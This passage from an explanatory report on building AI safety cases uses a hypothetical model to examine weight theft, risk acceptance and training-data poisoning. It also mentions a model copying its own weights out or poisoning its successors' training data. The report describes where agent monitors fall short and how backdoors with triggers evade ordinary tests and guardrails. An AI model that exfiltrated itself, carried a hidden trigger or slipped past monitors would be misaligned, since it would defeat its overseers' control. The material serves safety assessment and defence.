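|  Strategy: Argue over each runtime control.
|
+- Goal 2: Account checks turn away known abusers.
|     Solution: account audit
+- Goal 3: Classifiers block harmful requests.
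|     Solution: red-team report
+- Goal 4: Monitors stop unauthorised actions.
      Solution: monitor tests
```

### Assuming that nobody steals the weights

The draft follows the rules of GSN. The assumption is clearly stated, and a careful reader will take Goal 1 to mean "safe if nobody steals the weights". But a board member who sees only the headline will think the claim is unconditional.

The word "Heron" also changes meaning partway through the argument. In Goal 1 it could mean the model wherever it runs, while Goals 2 to 4 concern only the hosted service. SCSC warns about the same slip with the word "software". An author may make a claim about software in general but support it with evidence about application software, which leaves the operating system unexamined.

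Assumptions are a poor way to handle anything that is the developer's own job. An AI company can reasonably assume that its processors do arithmetic correctly, because the manufacturer tests them and the company could add little to those tests. But preventing weight theft is the company's job, because it decides who can reach the storage servers and can gather evidence about how well it protects them.

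In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) ask for more than GSN requires. Assurance 2.0 is their stricter method for building safety cases, developed mainly for conventional systems such as flight controls. Developers who estimate their confidence in a case numerically have to give each assumption a probability and should justify it, for example from past experience. If the company had to state a 98% probability that nobody steals the weights by June, someone would ask how it arrived at that figure.

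The easiest fix is to turn the assumption into an undeveloped goal. This does not make the weights any safer, but readers can see from the hollow diamond that an argument is missing, whereas an assumption marks a place where the author meant to stop.

Reviewers also need a way to challenge a claim. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) point out in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* that the people who check an argument are fallible and prone to confirmation bias. Assurance 2.0 therefore has *defeaters*, which are recorded reasons why a claim might be false. A reviewer who is uneasy about the theft assumption first attaches a general doubt to it, then investigates and refines it into a specific one, such as "One administrator can copy the weights without anyone else's approval."

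While the defeater is open, the assumption counts as "unsupported", and so does every claim that depends on it, up to Goal 1. Goal 1 doesn't become "false", because a weakness in storage security does not prove that Heron is unsafe. The company can then do one of three things:

- It can refute the defeater, perhaps by showing that the storage system rejects requests with a single approval. The defeater stays in the file as a comment for later reviewers.
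- If the defeater is true, the company can change the argument, and perhaps the system, to remove the flaw.
- If the defeater is true but the flaw is insignificant, the company can accept it as a *residual doubt*.

GSN similarly uses a dashed arrow to mark a challenge and a cross to mark an element that the challenge has defeated. In the Heron draft, a successful challenge to one line leaves the whole case unsupported, however well the classifiers did in testing.

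### Leaving weight theft out of scope

If the company excludes theft, it should change the headline to something like "The hosted Heron service is safe to operate from January to June 2027." This is a good claim for a reader deciding only about the hosted service. The limit has to be in the headline itself, and the safety case should name the document that deals with stolen weights and the person responsible for it.

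A claim can be true but too narrow for the decision at hand. SCSC's example is "The system is safe on Tuesdays". A safety case that leaves out theft is too narrow for a board deciding whether to train and store a powerful model, because doing so creates a model that could be stolen.

Scope statements and assumptions are easy to confuse. Buhl and colleagues list assumptions as part of the scope, including assumptions about how well the safeguards work. SCSC separates the two and gives the example of an author who mistakenly writes "System has no common mode failures" (single causes that disable several parts at once) as context. That is a factual claim that might be wrong, so it should be an assumption. By the same reasoning, "This case covers the hosted service" belongs in the scope because it is a choice, while "The weights are secure" should be an assumption because it might be false.

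A risk that is excluded from a report's scope can still affect its argument. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 excludes threats in which intentional harm by people plays a central role, but it acknowledges that someone could poison the training data or otherwise sabotage training, and that the company's mitigations cannot definitively rule this out. A model altered in this way might then take the kind of harmful action that the report does cover. The report adds that the safeguards might work somewhat less well against such a model, because the poisoned data could contain detailed instructions for getting past them.

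Exclusion can also make a safety case look stronger. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a simple way to estimate confidence in a headline claim, which is to multiply together the confidence in everything that supports it. Suppose Heron's case has five branches, and the company is 95% confident in four of them but only 70% confident in the one about theft:

- With all five branches, confidence in the headline is 0.95⁴ × 0.70, or about 57%.
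- Without the theft branch, it is 0.95⁴, or about 81%.

Nothing about Heron has improved. Bloomfield and Rushby point out this effect themselves and note that the remaining branches no longer establish the original claim unless the deleted one was redundant. They have since developed better methods and no longer recommend this one for general use. Still, a reviewer who sees confidence rise between two versions of a safety case should check whether a branch was deleted.

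### Giving the risk its own branch

Assurance 2.0 has a strict rule for splitting a claim into parts. The subclaims S₁ to Sₙ, together with a *side-claim* W, have to imply the parent claim C:

W ∧ S₁ ∧ … ∧ Sₙ ⊃ C

The side-claim justifies how a claim is split. If a developer splits a claim by hazard, for example, the side-claim is that the list includes every hazard and that the argument covers them both separately and in combination. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that if the subclaims only "strongly suggest" the parent claim, either the step is a fallacy or some subclaims are missing.

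The Heron draft fails this test as soon as someone removes the theft assumption, because good filters do not imply that a stolen copy is harmless. The repaired version has a branch for runtime controls and four others:

```
Goal 1: From January to June 2027, the risk of a mass-casualty event
        from Heron stays below the company's limit, whoever runs the model.
|  Context: the system boundary, the limit, the list of attack steps
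|  Strategy: Argue over each group of attack steps.
|  Side-claim: The list is complete, combinations included, and the
|              five shares below add up to no more than the limit.
|
+- Goal 2: Misuse and misbehaviour on the hosted service stay within
|          their share of the limit.
|     Solution: red-team report, monitor tests
+- Goal 3: Theft of the weights stays within its share.
|     Solution: outside intrusion test, access audit
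+- Goal 4: Poisoned training data stays within its share.
|     Supported by: the training team's own safety case
+- Goal 5: Sabotage before deployment stays within its share.
|     Undeveloped
+- Goal 6: Attacks developed offline stay within their share.
      Solution: tests by attackers who had time to prepare
      Open defeater: "The testers had two weeks. Real attackers have months."
```

The claim "safe to deploy" now specifies a limit, a period and who is running the model. The company now has to support the claim that nobody steals the weights.

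The company cannot yet assert Goal 1, because Goal 5 has no argument and Goal 6 has an open defeater. Unlike the draft, which looked finished, this version shows the company what work remains. If the evidence never arrives, SCSC advises weakening the claim directly above the gap, then working upwards and rewording each claim that depended on it. Heron's headline claim would then have to exclude sabotage and offline attacks, in words that a board member would notice.

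A risk should get its own branch if it is large enough to affect the decision and the developer can get evidence about it. All four risks that runtime controls can't reach will usually qualify. The diagram can mislead, though, because every box is the same size, so a branch supported by occasional spot checks of training data looks just like one supported by thousands of test attacks.

Anthropic's report deals with this by grading the mitigating factors for each of its eight pathways to catastrophe as weak, moderate or strong. One pathway is that the model poisons the training data of its successors. Anthropic rates the model's apparent lack of inclination to do this as strong. It rates its data review as moderate, because the automatic filters cover much of the training data but not all of it, and the hope that future audits will be better as weak. The ratings make it clear that the argument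 depends mainly on the model's disposition.

The ratings also show where branches depend on the same factor. Lack of inclination is a moderate or strong factor in all eight pathways, so if Anthropic has misjudged it, all eight arguments weaken together. Heron's branches could also share a weakness. If one administrator can both copy the weights and switch off the hosted service's classifiers, a single dishonest person could defeat Goals 2 and 3.

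The side-claim about completeness is the hardest part to support. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest supporting it with evidence that the developer diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. That evidence is about the process, and a diligent team can still overlook something, as Anthropic did with its contractor platforms. Anthropic claims more modestly that its eight pathways are "sufficiently representative" for a strong case against each to give reasonably high assurance overall.

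### Accepting the risk that remains

No branch will reduce its risk to zero, so someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. *Assessing Confidence in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) gives the example of a system that can tolerate two faults. The designers have good reason to think this is enough for any expected mission, but three faults could still occur. They can estimate how likely that is and how bad it would be, then either review the design or accept the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby insist that this decision be conscious and recorded in the safety case.

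Safety engineers call the person who makes this decision the risk owner. British regulation gives the risk owner a standard, "as low as reasonably practicable". Roughly, the owner keeps reducing the risk until the cost of the next step would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Feakins and colleagues recommend this standard for frontier AI, partly because multiplying probability by severity doesn't work for existential catastrophes. If the severity is effectively infinite, even a negligible probability looks unacceptable.

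Under the standard, a developer can stop spending while a large risk remains if every further measure is very expensive. The record therefore has to state the size of the remaining risk as well as the reason for stopping. An honest headline for Heron might end with "except for theft by a state intelligence service, which the chief executive accepted on 14 December 2026".

Acceptance is the easiest of the four treatments to abuse, because a structural limit sounds unavoidable. A developer should accept only the risk that remains after applying locks, audits, background checks and all other measures outside the runtime controls. Under Assurance 2.0, a developer can accept a confirmed defeater only if the flaw is insignificant, so the theft of a dangerous model's weights does not qualify.

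Another problem is who is entitled to accept the risk. Unlike a factory owner who accepts the risk of losing the factory to fire, a chief executive who accepts a risk of mass casualties does so mostly on behalf of strangers. Feakins and colleagues write that regulators, users and developers need to decide how much residual risk they will tolerate, and approval by one company officer falls well short of that.

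### A register entry

GSN has no standard element for recording who is responsible for a claim or when the claim expires. Safety engineers keep such details in a hazard log, often linked to a tracking system that assigns each action to someone. A developer can log structural limits the same way, with one entry for each attack step. The details in this example are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
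| Attack step | An outsider copies Heron's weights from the storage servers. |
| Why runtime controls cannot reach it | The copying sends nothing through the model's inputs, outputs or actions, and no feasible runtime control would change that. |
| Control that carries it instead | Two people must approve any access to the weights, and the network caps outgoing traffic. |
| Evidence | Section 4 of the outside intrusion test, November 2026; the latest quarterly access audit |
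| Owner | The head of security, by name |
| Residual risk | A 1–2% chance of theft by criminal groups over six months; no estimate for states. The chief executive accepted this on 14 December 2026. |
| Events that force a review | A confirmed intrusion, a failed test, a new storage site, a more capable model on the same servers, or 30 June 2027 |

The evidence field names a section because SCSC advises against citing whole documents, where the reader has to guess which part matters. The owner and the person who accepts the residual risk should be different people. Otherwise the head of security would both run the controls and decide whether they are good enough.

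"No estimate for states" is the most important phrase in the entry. Goal 1 applies "whoever runs the model", which includes a foreign intelligence service, but the evidence for Goal 3 does not cover one. Nobody would have noticed this mismatch if the field had contained only "low". The company has to either get better evidence or state the exception in the headline.

The review events matter because the entry can become wrong even if nothing in the theft branch changes. If the company moves a much more capable model onto the same servers, the security measures are as good as before, but a theft would do more harm and more people would want to attempt one.

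### How much one safety case should cover

Safety engineers disagree with some AI safety researchers about whether a single safety case should cover a system's whole life. Feakins and colleagues think it should. They criticise a proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case" because decisions at different stages affect one another, and splitting them up prevents anyone from evaluating the whole. In their example, the main goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They divide this goal into two hazards, deceptive behaviour and help with weapons of mass destruction, and for each they base their argument on controls during development, during deployment and after deployment.

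Habli and colleagues also favour a whole-system argument, which they build from linked GSN modules on ethics, the wider system and the AI model. Their example is an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis. The clinical claim is that the system will not needlessly recommend a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose pressure is already high. This depends on the technical claim that training penalised the model for such recommendations. If two teams argued these claims separately, each team could be satisfied with its own argument while the patient remained at risk.

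A narrow case is easier to examine than a broad one. Habli and colleagues grant that a narrow focus can produce stronger and more detailed evidence. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 runs to more than fifty pages for one model and one class of risk, and SCSC reports that reviewers too often have to do "industrial archaeology" to find out what the argument is. A single document on every risk from data collection to retirement would be even harder to follow, and few reviewers would be competent to judge all of it, since an expert on network intrusion may know little about training data.

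Narrow cases are workable only if someone joins them explicitly. Feakins and colleagues note that safety and security cases have historically been separate fields, so an AI company may well have one team writing about the model's behaviour and another writing about its servers. The safety team assumes the security team will prevent theft, while the security team might tolerate some risk of theft because the safety team has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. Each document looks reasonable alone, but together they are circular, because a thief can remove the refusals by further training.

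In GSN, an author can make the connection with an *away goal*, which repeats, word for word, a claim that another module argues for. The author then also asserts that the two modules' contexts and assumptions are consistent. For a more complicated connection, a separate *contract* module can argue for that consistency. GSN forbids any chain of support that loops back on itself, so a reviewer who drew the two teams' cases in one diagram would find the circular argument. One claim can also support several others, so a company that organises its case by hazard, as Feakins and colleagues do, can write the theft argument once and link it to each hazard that a stolen copy could cause.

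Suppose Heron's safety team needs the claim "Nobody copies the weights between January and June," but the security team's module provides only "No criminal group copies the weights from the main storage servers between January and June." A casual cross-reference ("see the security case") would hide the difference. Writing the two claims side by side in a contract shows that the security team's claim leaves out state attackers, the company's own staff and any copies kept elsewhere, such as backups. The security team can extend its evidence to cover these, or the safety team can narrow its headline claim. Until one of them does, the company has two narrow safety cases that don't combine into an argument that Heron as a whole is safe.

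## Theft of model weights

The theft branch of Heron's safety case claims that the risk from stolen weights "stays within its share" of the company's limit. That risk is the product of two quantities:

risk from theft = probability of a theft × expected harm if one happens

Locks, approvals and limits on network traffic make theft less likely. Once someone has a copy of the weights, the developer can influence the harm only through what it built into them beforehand.

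### Why a theft is final

A hosted model has several layers of protection, and an attacker has to get past all of them. If four layers each stopped 90% of harmful requests, and their failures were independent, one harmful request in 10,000 would get through. A stolen copy keeps only one of these layers, trained refusal, which the thief can remove with further training.

The thief also avoids most of the cost of building a model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. With the weights in hand, the thief needs only the model's architecture (the layout of its layers), which the weights may reveal, and computers to run it on. RAND estimated the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words).

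The largest models still take substantial hardware and skill to run. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, conclude that misuse of the largest downloadable models is therefore concentrated among well-resourced actors. The same should be true of stolen models, though this does little to reduce the risk if the thief is a government.

Stolen access is much easier to deal with than stolen weights. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, in April 2026 contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. They could access one of those models, Claude Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody had accessed the weights.

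A developer cannot disable a stolen copy of a model or send it a safety update. It may never learn of the theft, because copying leaves the original in place. RAND says that one leading model has leaked, and arguably a second, and describes the loss as irreversible. It cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

### Theft, self-copying and distillation

People use "model theft" for three different events, which belong in different parts of the safety case.

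| Event | What the taker ends up with | Can the developer watch it happen? | Place in Heron's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person copies the weights | The model itself | Only through security logs | Goal 3, theft |
| The model copies its own weights out | The model itself, beyond the developer's control | Yes, if a monitor checks its commands | Goal 2, the hosted service |
| A rival distils the model | A different model that imitates it | Yes, while the rival collects answers | Goal 2, the hosted service |

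A monitor for self-copying has to act quickly. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes an AI supervisor that reviewed the work of its internal coding agents and caught 91% of 187 synthetic attacks designed to be subtle. But for most employees, the company guaranteed only that the supervisor ran on at least 10% of code edits and commands. It also reviewed work only after the agents had acted, which is too late to stop a model from copying itself, so the developer needs a control that blocks the copying command.

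The same report describes a check that does come before the action. Agents usually have to ask the user before running a command that is not on an approved list. Anthropic considers this review weak against even simple attempts to make a malicious command look relevant, probably because users rarely see one.

The developer can defend against distillation by limiting how many answers a customer collects and making those answers less useful for training a copy. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic shows users a summary of the model's reasoning and uses a smaller model to paraphrase the remarks the main model makes between actions. The company tested these defences by training other models on real transcripts. Those models gained clearly less skill at coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against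 someone who tries to bypass them.

These results are evidence about a runtime control. If Heron's company filed them under theft, the theft branch would contain respectable measurements that have nothing to do with stealing the weights.

Anthropic expects that as developers check customers more carefully and make distillation harder, stealing the weights will become comparatively more attractive. Better runtime controls could therefore raise the probability of theft, so a developer that improves them should re-estimate that probability.

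### Making the claim checkable

"Theft stays within its share" needs an estimate of the probability of theft, and nobody can check one without knowing which thieves and which copies it covers. A more precise subclaim for Heron might read:

```
Goal 3.1: From 1 January to 30 June 2027, the chance that a listed
          attacker obtains a usable copy of Heron's weights is at most 2%.
|  Attackers: criminal groups, hacktivists, rival companies, and staff
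|             who cannot get access to systems that hold the weights
|  Copies:    main storage, backups, versions saved during training,
|             compressed versions, servers at every cloud provider,
|             and copies lent to outside testers
|  Left out:  state programmes, and anyone at the company or a provider
|             who can get access to systems that hold the weights
```

The list of copies matters because a thief needs to steal only one. A company could guard its main storage well and still have the model stolen from a forgotten backup.

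The period an estimate covers matters because a thief keeps the model after the period ends. If the chance of theft is 2% in each half-year and the periods are independent, the chance of at least one theft in five years is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. As long as the company stores the weights, they can be stolen, even after it retires the model from service. This risk stops mattering only when the model's abilities have become so common that a stolen copy adds little.

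A few years without a theft are poor evidence that the chance of theft is as low as 2% per half-year. Suppose the company has gone three years, or six half-years, without one. If the true chance were 39% in each half-year, there would still be about a 5% chance of six half-years without a theft, so at the 95% confidence level the record rules out only chances above 39%. To support "at most 2%" at the same level, the company would need 149 half-years without a theft, or almost 75 years. Both calculations assume that the company would have noticed every theft.

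The evidence therefore has to come from tests of the security controls. Anthropic's February report sorts the company's controls into three types: preventive controls block attacks, detective controls identify attacks in progress, and responsive controls contain the damage. They address six kinds of attack, including physical attacks, compromised suppliers and break-ins at the cloud provider.

A developer can test a control of this sort, such as a limit on outgoing network traffic. RAND puts the size of frontier models in the terabytes. Copying two terabytes takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but more than 18 days at a hundredth of that speed. The limit slows the thief down, but staff still have to notice the theft. An outside team can measure how long that takes by staging a harmless imitation of a theft. The limit is valuable if staff reliably notice within two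 days, but it hardly matters if they take a month. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* reports that setting limits had the side benefit of forcing the company to learn how data was leaving its systems.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's study provides the scale most often used to describe how well a company protects its weights. Each level corresponds to the strongest attackers that the security should be able to stop.

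| Level | Attackers that the security should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts with moderate effort |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state-level hacking organisations, in their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable of those organisations, in their top-priority operations |

Levels 4 and 5 differ largely in how high a priority the attacker gives the theft. An intelligence service that would spend a modest amount on an ordinary target might spend vastly more on a model it considered decisive for national security. A company's security can therefore become inadequate because its model has improved.

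RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from frontier AI companies. It compiled a list of ways to steal model weights and asked the experts how feasible each would be for five categories of attacker. The published scores are rounded averages. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and the experts sometimes disagreed significantly.

A RAND security level is a structured expert judgment, and a developer can't convert "level three" into "at most a 2% chance of theft" without further argument. The scale covers only the theft, copying or imitation of weights. RAND left protection against tampering to others, so a company at level five could still have a saboteur altering its training code.

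### The December 2026 security reviews

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level three (SL-3). Mehta's summary of the story, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), reports that the companies' defences may work against criminals but could fail against skilled hackers working for a foreign government. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) gives the same rating.

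*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the "highly vulnerable" rating to two people familiar with the matter. Unnamed sources would be weak support for a claim in a safety case, because a reviewer needs to know who carried out the assessment and which systems it covered. The story is more useful as a defeater, since a developer that claims to be safe from state hackers now has to explain why these reviews are wrong or out of date.

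Other evidence also supports the rating. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes an earlier report, which concluded that neither the data centres nor the AI companies could prevent state-level attackers from stealing weights. Anthropic concedes the main point about its own security.

Rosen recommends isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting what employees can access, all of which would slow the development of new models. Rosen also wants the government to share classified threat assessments and expertise, which a company cannot obtain on its own. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks AI companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies have started to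 hire people with relevant experience.

### Who falls outside Anthropic's claim

Anthropic's February report claims to protect the weights of its more capable models against most non-state attackers, such as cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It explicitly excludes three groups:

- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example with new attack methods or by recruiting an insider;
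- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can develop attacks based on previously unknown software flaws;
- sophisticated insiders.

The company says defending against sophisticated insiders and the most capable states would take more investment in security than it has yet made. In its August report, it keeps the same limits and adds that no frontier developer currently meets the higher standard.

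Anthropic defines a "sophisticated insider" by access rather than skill. The term covers any insider who has persistent access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access to them. An engineer with no hacking experience qualifies if the job involves running the model.

Under this definition, the claim does not cover the employees best placed to steal the weights, which also affects how much credit some controls deserve. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to the weights, which ought to be a good defence against a lone dishonest engineer. But an engineer who can request access is a sophisticated insider, so the company's claim does not cover that case. The approval rule still supports the claim, because an outside hacker who takes over one employee's account also needs a second approval.

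RAND's third level includes insider threats, so a developer that excludes everyone with access to the weights from its threat model will struggle to show that it fully meets that level, however well it keeps out criminals. This is consistent with Rosen's assessment.

Anthropic recommends a higher security standard than it claims to meet. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, includes recommendations for the whole industry. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that these call for RAND's security level four and for protection against insiders, including the chief executive.

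### Whether a cloud provider's staff are insiders

Anthropic offers its models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so those companies' employees run some of the machines. The LessWrong forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that an AI company's weights are no more secure than its computing providers. Anthropic had committed to withstanding corporate espionage. The post argues that this includes espionage teams at the companies that host the weights, and that Anthropic probably could not stop them.

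According to the post, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied briefly that a policy update of 14 May, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern. The critic's best interpretation is that a provider's employees count as "insiders" and its executives as "sophisticated insiders", though this wording does not come from the policy.

Anthropic has a reasonable case for defining "insider" by access. Someone who can reach the weights is dangerous whoever employs them, and it is very hard to protect data from a company that physically controls the machine. But most readers will take "insider" to mean an Anthropic employee, while Anthropic's definition also includes many people it did not hire and cannot dismiss.

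The February definition refers to access but not to an employer, so it does not settle the dispute. If an engineer at a cloud provider copied the weights for the provider's own AI team, the theft would be corporate espionage, which Anthropic's claim covers, but the engineer might also be a sophisticated insider, whom the claim excludes. A reviewer could not tell from the report whether the theft would falsify the claim. The Heron claim avoids this problem by specifying which of the providers' staff it excludes.

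### What still works after a theft

If a developer cannot rule out theft by a state, the second quantity in the formula, the harm a stolen copy could do, matters a great deal. The developer might reduce this harm by leaving a dangerous capability out of the model, or by training the model so that later modification doesn't restore the capability.

Leaving a capability out of a model protects better against weight theft than training the model to refuse, because a model that refuses still has the knowledge and retraining can remove the refusals. If the model never learned the material, the thief has to find it and train the model on it.

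Suppose a developer removes cyberattack material from a new model's training data and, to measure the effect, also trains a version with the material left in. In this invented example, the unfiltered version scores 90% on a hacking test and the filtered one 80%, while the developer's previous model scored 30%.

Removing the material doubles the share of the test's tasks that the model fails, from 10% to 20%, but this cancels only a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. A modest effect is plausible because hacking relies heavily on general programming and problem-solving skills, which a developer wants to keep. Removing material may work better for dangers that depend on rare facts, such as some details of weapons production, although a thief can give the model a document that contains the missing facts.

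An inability argument needs a score low enough to show that the model could not do serious harm, and 80% is far too high. The test also measures the model before anyone has retrained it. A thief with cyberattack material could train the model on it and perhaps recover some of the lost points.

Training that resists later modification would address this problem. Ideally, any attempt to restore the missing ability would fail or damage the model so badly that it was useless. Current models are far from this. Tse and colleagues cite research in which malicious retraining made downloadable models capable of dangerous applications. They add that even ordinary, well-intentioned retraining can accidentally weaken a model's safety training. One person's modified copy can then spread to many others.

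A developer that claims its model resists retraining should state how much effort the model can withstand. Heron's company might claim that "a skilled team with 10,000 examples and a month of computing time cannot raise Heron's score on the hacking test above 20%". It would then give an outside team the weights and that budget. If the team fails, the company has evidence only about the methods the team tried. A thief could try other methods for years, and the company could not close the thief's account after a suspicious attempt. Without such a test, the safety case should assume that a thief can remove the model's refusals and recover any knowledge that was removed from it.

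Tse and colleagues recommend setting stricter capability limits for models whose weights a developer plans to publish, because few controls remain after publication. The same reasoning applies to a developer that can't keep a state from stealing its model. Such a developer should test what the model can do without safeguards and after some retraining.

### What the theft branch can claim today

A company with security like Anthropic's can honestly make a claim such as "Criminal groups, hacktivists and rival companies without inside access are unlikely to obtain Heron's weights from any of the listed copies between January and June 2027." Intrusion tests and access audits can support this claim. If the company adds a probability such as 2%, it should label the number as expert judgment and name the experts.

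The company cannot make the same claim about a determined intelligence service, or about people who already have access to the weights. For these attackers, the company should treat theft as a real possibility in its safety case and estimate the harm an unprotected copy could do. It should subtract from that estimate only the harm it has shown a copy could not do even after retraining. For hacking, this reduction would probably be small, because much of the skill overlaps with ordinary programming.

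Heron's headline claim is that the risk stays below the limit "whoever runs the model". If Heron is dangerous enough that one theft by a state would push the risk above the limit, the company has to remove those words, raise its security to at least level four, or postpone training a model it can't protect.

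## Poisoned training data

Goal 4 in Heron's safety case is the claim that the risk from poisoned training data "stays within its share" of the company's limit. After a poisoning, the company still has the model and can study, retrain or withdraw it, whereas it can do almost nothing about a stolen copy. But poisoning is hard to detect, because a model with a backdoor behaves normally until the condition that triggers the backdoor occurs.

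### How altered data becomes altered behaviour

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of each training text. After every batch of texts, the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct continuation more likely. If a few hundred texts pair an unusual phrase with some behaviour, the model can learn to associate the two. The other texts rarely contain the phrase, so training on them does little to weaken the association.

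Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, give a definition for AI agents. An agent's policy π determines what it does when it observes o, which might be a web page or a customer's message. If an attacker has implanted a backdoor with the trigger t, then:

π(o) = π†(o) if o contains t
π(o) = π\*(o) otherwise

π† is the malicious behaviour and π\* the ordinary behaviour. Ordinary tests rarely contain t, so good scores on them are evidence only about π\*.

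Once Heron is deployed, deleting the poisoned texts would not change the model. Runtime controls can act only on the effects of the poisoning, and only when those effects are recognisable. Boisvert and colleagues poisoned a web-browsing agent so that it sent its user's information to an outside server. They then used two guardrail models, which classify unsafe content, to check the agent's inputs and actions. The agent leaked information in about 92% of tasks without a guardrail, 85% with one guardrail and 93% with the other.

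A firm block on sending data to unknown addresses would probably work better, because it forbids a specific action. But Boisvert and colleagues point out that an attacker could choose another action, such as deleting data or changing permissions.

### Where poisoned data can come from

Anthropic trained Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on a mix of public web data, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. Some developers also start from a base model trained by someone else. Different people can tamper with each data source and with the base model.

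| Source | Who could alter it | What the developer can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Public web pages | Anyone who can publish or edit a page | The address and date of each copy, but rarely the author |
| Purchased data and contractors' work | The supplier, its staff, or an intruder | The supplier's name and, if the contract requires it, who wrote each example |
| A base model from elsewhere | Whoever trained or distributed it | Often nothing beyond the finished weights |
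| Data written by an AI model | The model itself, or anyone who controls what it reads | Nearly everything, including the instructions, the outputs and the code |

Web data is the easiest training data for an attacker to reach. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of one widely used training dataset. According to the paper, researchers know less about how feasible it is to infiltrate a contractor. Anthropic's lapse on its human feedback platforms is relevant because developers normally train on such contractors' ratings. An attacker who got a job with one of the vendors could also have submitted poisoned ratings.

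The sorting test gives a different result for data written by an AI model. Planting text on a website is a structural limit, but harmful examples written by one of the developer's own models are that model's outputs, so a monitor on it might catch them. Heron's company should therefore split "someone poisons the data" into separate entries in its register.

### Why 250 documents can be enough

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of a model's training data, such as 0.1%, to poison it. Developers could therefore argue that larger models were harder to poison through web data, because they train on more text. At 0.1%, an attacker would have to plant 260 million tokens unnoticed to poison a model trained on 260 billion.

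Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights), using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. For the two smallest sizes, they also varied the amount of clean data. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

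The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It did not work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked reliably at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the later and smaller stage of training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

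A claim like "99.99% of our training data comes from trusted sources" therefore adds very little to a safety case. The remaining 0.01% of 260 billion tokens is 26 million tokens, about 60 times what the attack needed.

The study is weaker evidence about what a real attacker could achieve. Gibberish is easy to measure but not very dangerous, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether more complicated behaviour, such as an agent taking harmful actions in a particular setting, needs more documents. They also did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive realistic safety training, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. Frontier models have far more than 13 billion parameters, so applying the result to them is an extrapolation,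 but it is reasonable because the study found no trend across a twentyfold range of model sizes.

### Poisoned lessons for agents

Boisvert and colleagues studied more dangerous behaviour. They fine-tuned agents for two standard tests: τ-Bench, in which an agent handles customer service with software tools, and WebArena, in which it completes tasks on websites. The backdoor made the agent leak confidential user information, and the attacker could plant it in three ways:

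- A data supplier slips poisoned examples into the training set.
- A model provider publishes a base model that already has the backdoor, and the developer trains it further on clean data.
- An attacker plants instructions in a web page or tool. A strong "teacher" model obeys them while the developer is recording its work, and the recordings then train a cheaper "student" model.

The table shows how often the finished agent leaked data when the trigger was present.

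| Route | τ-Bench | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples from a supplier | 97% (100 examples) | 99% (454 examples) |
| Backdoored base model, after clean training | Above 90% | 100% |
| Poisoned web page or tool | 100% (200 examples) | 92% (1,242 examples) |

On τ-Bench, 40 poisoned examples had no effect and 80 caused leaks in only 1% of tasks, but 100 caused leaks in 97%. The poisoned agents did their ordinary tasks about as well as agents trained on clean data, so a developer monitoring task performance would not have noticed the poisoning.

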